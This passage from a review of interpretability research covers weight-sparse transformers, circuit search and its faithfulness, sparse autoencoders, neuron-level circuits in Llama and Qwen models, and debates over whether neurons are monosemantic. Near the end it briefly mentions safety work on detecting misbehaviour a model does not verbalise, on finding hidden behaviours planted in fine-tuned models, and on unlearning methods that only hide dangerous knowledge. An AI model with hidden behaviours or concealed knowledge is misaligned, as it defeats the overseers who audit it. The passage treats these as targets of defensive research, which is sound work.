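Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to prevent the problem during training. They trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

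Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would fill the matrices with nonzero weights again.

To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a chosen loss when they mean-ablated everything outside it. They measured a circuit's size by its number of connections (nonzero weights).

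These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary model that had a similar loss on its training text. Removing a circuit but keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think one could find this circuit without any examples of the task.

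They are less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and other components, which they left out of their description, have another 1,217. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. This explanation correctly predicted two mistakes by the full model. The model closed long nested lists with too few brackets because the extra tokens diluted the average, and it closed a flat list with too many because an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket.

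Sparse models have more readable weights, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are designed for dense blocks of numbers. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues doubt that this approach will ever reach the most capable models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult in November 2026.

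They also made a first attempt to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

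### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model for two of three tasks, with mixed results for the third. Drori then applied the same search to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

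In another test, Drori used only sentences in which two people had different genders to search for circuits. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. These circuits evidently relied on a shortcut that the full model didn't.

The final normalisation is part of the problem. It enlarges whatever the ablations leave in the residual stream, so a few small contributions can determine the answer. Freezing its divisor made the circuits larger but not reliably more faithful. Drori also used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which may give more faithful circuits. The results are a reason for caution about the search method, but they don't show that sparse training itself fails.

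In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. For each weight, they found the tokens where the predictions changed most and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed only if, on new text, restoring the weight just where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

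| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made individual weights about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but about 90% of the nonzero weights still had none. Some of those may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since the rules refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes, only when it matters.

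## How much of a model's behaviour can neurons explain?

Outlier neurons are a small part of any model. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) took the low share of universal neurons (1 to 5%) as a sign that single neurons can't explain most behaviour. Anthropic (2023) had already argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because so many neurons each respond to unrelated things.

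Early attempts to label neurons supported this view. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started reported that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore turned to units that a second network learns from the model's activations.

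### Sparse autoencoders

The most common network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given a vector of activations $x$, it computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The entries of $f$ are the activations of its features. There are usually many more features than entries in $x$, but training keeps most of them at zero on any given token while making $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. If a neuron fires on both legal citations and Korean text, an SAE could in principle learn a separate feature for each.

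An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and the errors can make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs in several layers at once. Adding the errors back in restores the original predictions but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

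### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether SAEs give smaller circuits than neurons do. They gave Llama-3.1-8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model has to continue with "does" or "do". Each training sentence has a counterpart that calls for the other verb form. The quantity to explain, $m$, is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one.

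Ablating each of the model's 458,752 neurons in turn would be slow, so they estimate each neuron's importance from a derivative:

$$\text{Attr} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the sentence and on its counterpart. The estimate would be exact if $m$ depended linearly on $a$. An older method, integrated gradients, accounts for curvature by averaging the derivative over several points between $a'$ and $a$. Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which holds the RMSNorm divisor, the attention weights and part of the Swish function fixed at their values on the sentence. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their setup.

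Swish multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so a gated neuron with gate input $g$ and linear input $u$ has activation $\text{sigmoid}(g)\,g\,u$. RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant and halves the derivative through each of the other two factors, $g$ and $u$. Without the halving, the contributions through $g$ and those through $u$ would each add up to the whole activation, counting it twice.

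For an earlier neuron $j$ and a later neuron $k$ at the same token, these rules give a direct connection of

$$\frac{a_j\,\text{sigmoid}(g)}{2s}\left[u\,(w_{\text{gate}}^{k} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{j}) + g\,(w_{\text{in}}^{k} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{j})\right]$$

where $s$ is the RMSNorm divisor before neuron $k$. The two dot products are the virtual weights between the neurons, and everything else depends on the text. A large virtual weight adds nothing if neuron $j$ is silent, so this method avoids many of the interference weights that clutter a list made from weights alone. The price is that the circuit describes only the texts someone has run.

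To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons, mean-ablated all the others and measured how much of the logit difference remained on new sentences. They also ablated the circuit itself, which should remove the difference. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of SAE features had to be about as large.

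Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which have no special meaning, instead of the activations inside the layer. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs.

This is strong evidence that SAEs aren't necessary for small circuits, but 200 neurons don't produce the whole prediction. The ablated neurons still contribute their average over similar sentences, which probably includes the information that a verb comes next, and the attention heads still run normally. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two forms of a verb.

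It also has far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, with up to 500,000 connections between them, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the effect. (They call this 10% of the candidates, though it is 20% of 500,000.) A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but reading through 100,000 connections would take far longer.

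### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Ameisen, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers had traced this computation in a different model using transcoders. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RelP identified 257 important neurons for the Dallas question. From these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

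| Group | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | fires on "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | represents statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | fires on various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | represents Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | fires on "is" in sentences about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | promotes words that end in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a chosen number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "State" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

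The neurons fit their labels less closely than the circuit diagram suggests. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The 23 neurons are also fewer than a tenth of those RelP selected, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because they were easy to describe. The researchers also chose the steering strength for each group, so these experiments are better evidence of what the neurons can do than of how much the model's normal answer depends on them.

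A test of a single neuron is more convincing because it covers all 50 questions in the dataset. Neuron 23.8079, from the "Say a capital" group, has a negative activation on these questions. Arora and colleagues scaled this activation to values between zero and twice its normal size. On most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, which is the answer to the first step of the question.

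### The smallest network that predicts anything

The circuit for verbs depends on the usual output of thousands of other neurons. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, impose a stricter condition by setting everything outside the circuit to zero. They looked for a set of weights that can predict the next token from the current token alone, as a table of word pairs (bigrams) would. After "United", for example, these weights should give "States" a high probability whatever came before.

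Their units are single weights instead of neurons. They froze the model and trained a mask $M$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight, to minimise

$$\text{CrossEntropy}(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_M) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}$$

where $P_M$ is the masked model's prediction and the second term is the average mask value times a constant $\lambda$. The first term rewards a match with the bigram table, and the second rewards switching weights off. During training, they pushed the mask values towards exactly 0 or 1.

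In Pythia 1B, the per-token losses of a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (fewer than two million) had a correlation of 0.959 with those of the bigram table. The full model's best comparable figure is 0.632, because it uses much more of the context. Performance levelled off at about 10 million weights in every Pythia and GPT-2 model tested, so the subnetwork is a smaller share of a larger model. These counts exclude the embeddings, the unembedding and LayerNorm's parameters, which were kept intact.

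The first MLP layer contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. This helps explain why removing universal neurons from the first layer of GPT-2 small did so much damage. Chang and Bergen also report that removing the bigram subnetwork from a full model makes its predictions much worse.

However, training a mask can create a function as well as find an existing one. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, though these matched the bigram table less well and did best when the researchers inserted trained embeddings. Finding a subnetwork is therefore weaker evidence than the damage from removing it. A bigram table is also about the simplest thing a language model could compute, so the result is a starting point for explaining other circuits but covers little of what makes these models useful.

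### Do most neurons have one job?

In late 2026, the interpretability research company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. In an October essay, Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

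Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

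Cammarata's main claim is that a neuron's jobs end up together through recursive generalization, in which an existing job extends to related ones. Under superposition, by contrast, a network combines unrelated concepts because they rarely interfere, so the combination is arbitrary. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

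The essay also challenges the original example of superposition. In an image model, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Linsefors reaches a similar view of MLP neurons for different reasons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than MLP neurons do, and a method that splits MLP weights into separate parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons.

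Not everyone accepts this. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from August 2026, treats polysemantic neurons as one of two main obstacles to reading weights, and the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives superposition as an explanation for them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supply most of the measurements for Goodfire's case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

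They then traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages where the neuron fired. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

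Random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and a judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only 16% of its picks would be right. The simulation result is better evidence that the descriptions capture what matters, because it tests how the rest of the model responds to the predicted activations.

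How much neurons explain may also depend on whether the model is a mixture of experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts are much less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers, perhaps because the router sends each expert a narrower range of text. Cammarata, however, found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

### What a neuron writes, whatever makes it fire

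Shone and Dunlap address polysemanticity differently, by looking at a neuron's output. Judging by the texts that activate it, their "John" neuron would appear to have two unrelated functions, but it adds "John" in both cases, which suggests it has only one.

To read output vectors from earlier layers, they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. The unembedding alone misses whatever later layers do to a vector. The J-lens estimates this from Jacobians, tables of derivatives that describe how a small change at one point in the network changes a later result. If $\bar{J}$ is their average over many positions in many texts, the readout for a neuron is roughly

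$$W_U\,\bar{J}\,w_{\text{out}}$$

This is the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ with an average correction for the layers in between. Computing the correction requires running the model, so the readout no longer depends on the weights alone. The readout can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts.

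Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If that holds generally, one can compare neurons from different layers without first translating between the layers.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so few facts depend on a single one. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. An explanation of how a model knows one fact would therefore be a long list of understandable contributions from many neurons, unlike the minimal circuits of one neuron and one later component.

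A fixed direction may still have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so ordinary neurons may not behave the same way. But a neuron also adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, and its readout doesn't show whether weak and strong activations have the same kind of effect.

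### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's ablation result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit.

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models. In Gemma 3 it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold:

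| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.84. Dravid and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.68 for neurons that recur across Pythia models. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different models and criteria, but it suggests that recurring neurons could make up a smaller share of the neurons a prediction depends on as models grow.

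Part of the rise may come from the budget, which allows the loss to increase by 2.9%. Larger models have a lower loss, so their allowed increase is smaller in absolute terms. It is 0.087 for a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a loss of 2.

inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together would bring the share needed down to 12%.

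They also questioned whether expert neurons are as selective as they look. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. They haven't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

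These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function, because they measure how many neurons a prediction depends on, not how clear each neuron's function is. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, reading the 286,000 descriptions needed for a single token would take more than two working years at one minute each.

The sparsity figures also come from a different kind of test than the 200-neuron circuit for verbs. That circuit has to preserve one choice in similar sentences, with the other neurons set to their average values. In the tests by Goodfire and inneratom-ai, the remaining neurons have to preserve predictions over the whole vocabulary on general text, with the others set to zero. This difference could explain much of the gap between hundreds of neurons and hundreds of thousands.

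### From named neurons to explained behaviour

It is uncertain whether the descriptions would hold on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability matters most where a model does something unexpected, so results on familiar documents are not enough. The post suggests testing on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and text with new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It reports no results on these inputs, so it identifies missing evidence but does not show that the descriptions fail. A description that predicts a neuron's effect on such text would be much more useful than one that summarises ordinary examples.

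Even with an accurate description of each neuron, most of the work of explaining a behaviour remains. For the Dallas question, someone who knows what each of the 257 neurons responds to must still find out which ones work together and what each group computes. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated system to group and describe them. A behaviour such as deception is likely to be much harder to explain, because it may extend over thousands of tokens and has no single pair of logits to compare.

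Some researchers now put less emphasis on complete explanations. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term focus on decomposing models into components. It now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The reasons are mainly practical, so the change is not evidence against using neurons to explain behaviour.

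Neurons can be useful for such work without a full account of the circuit. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.
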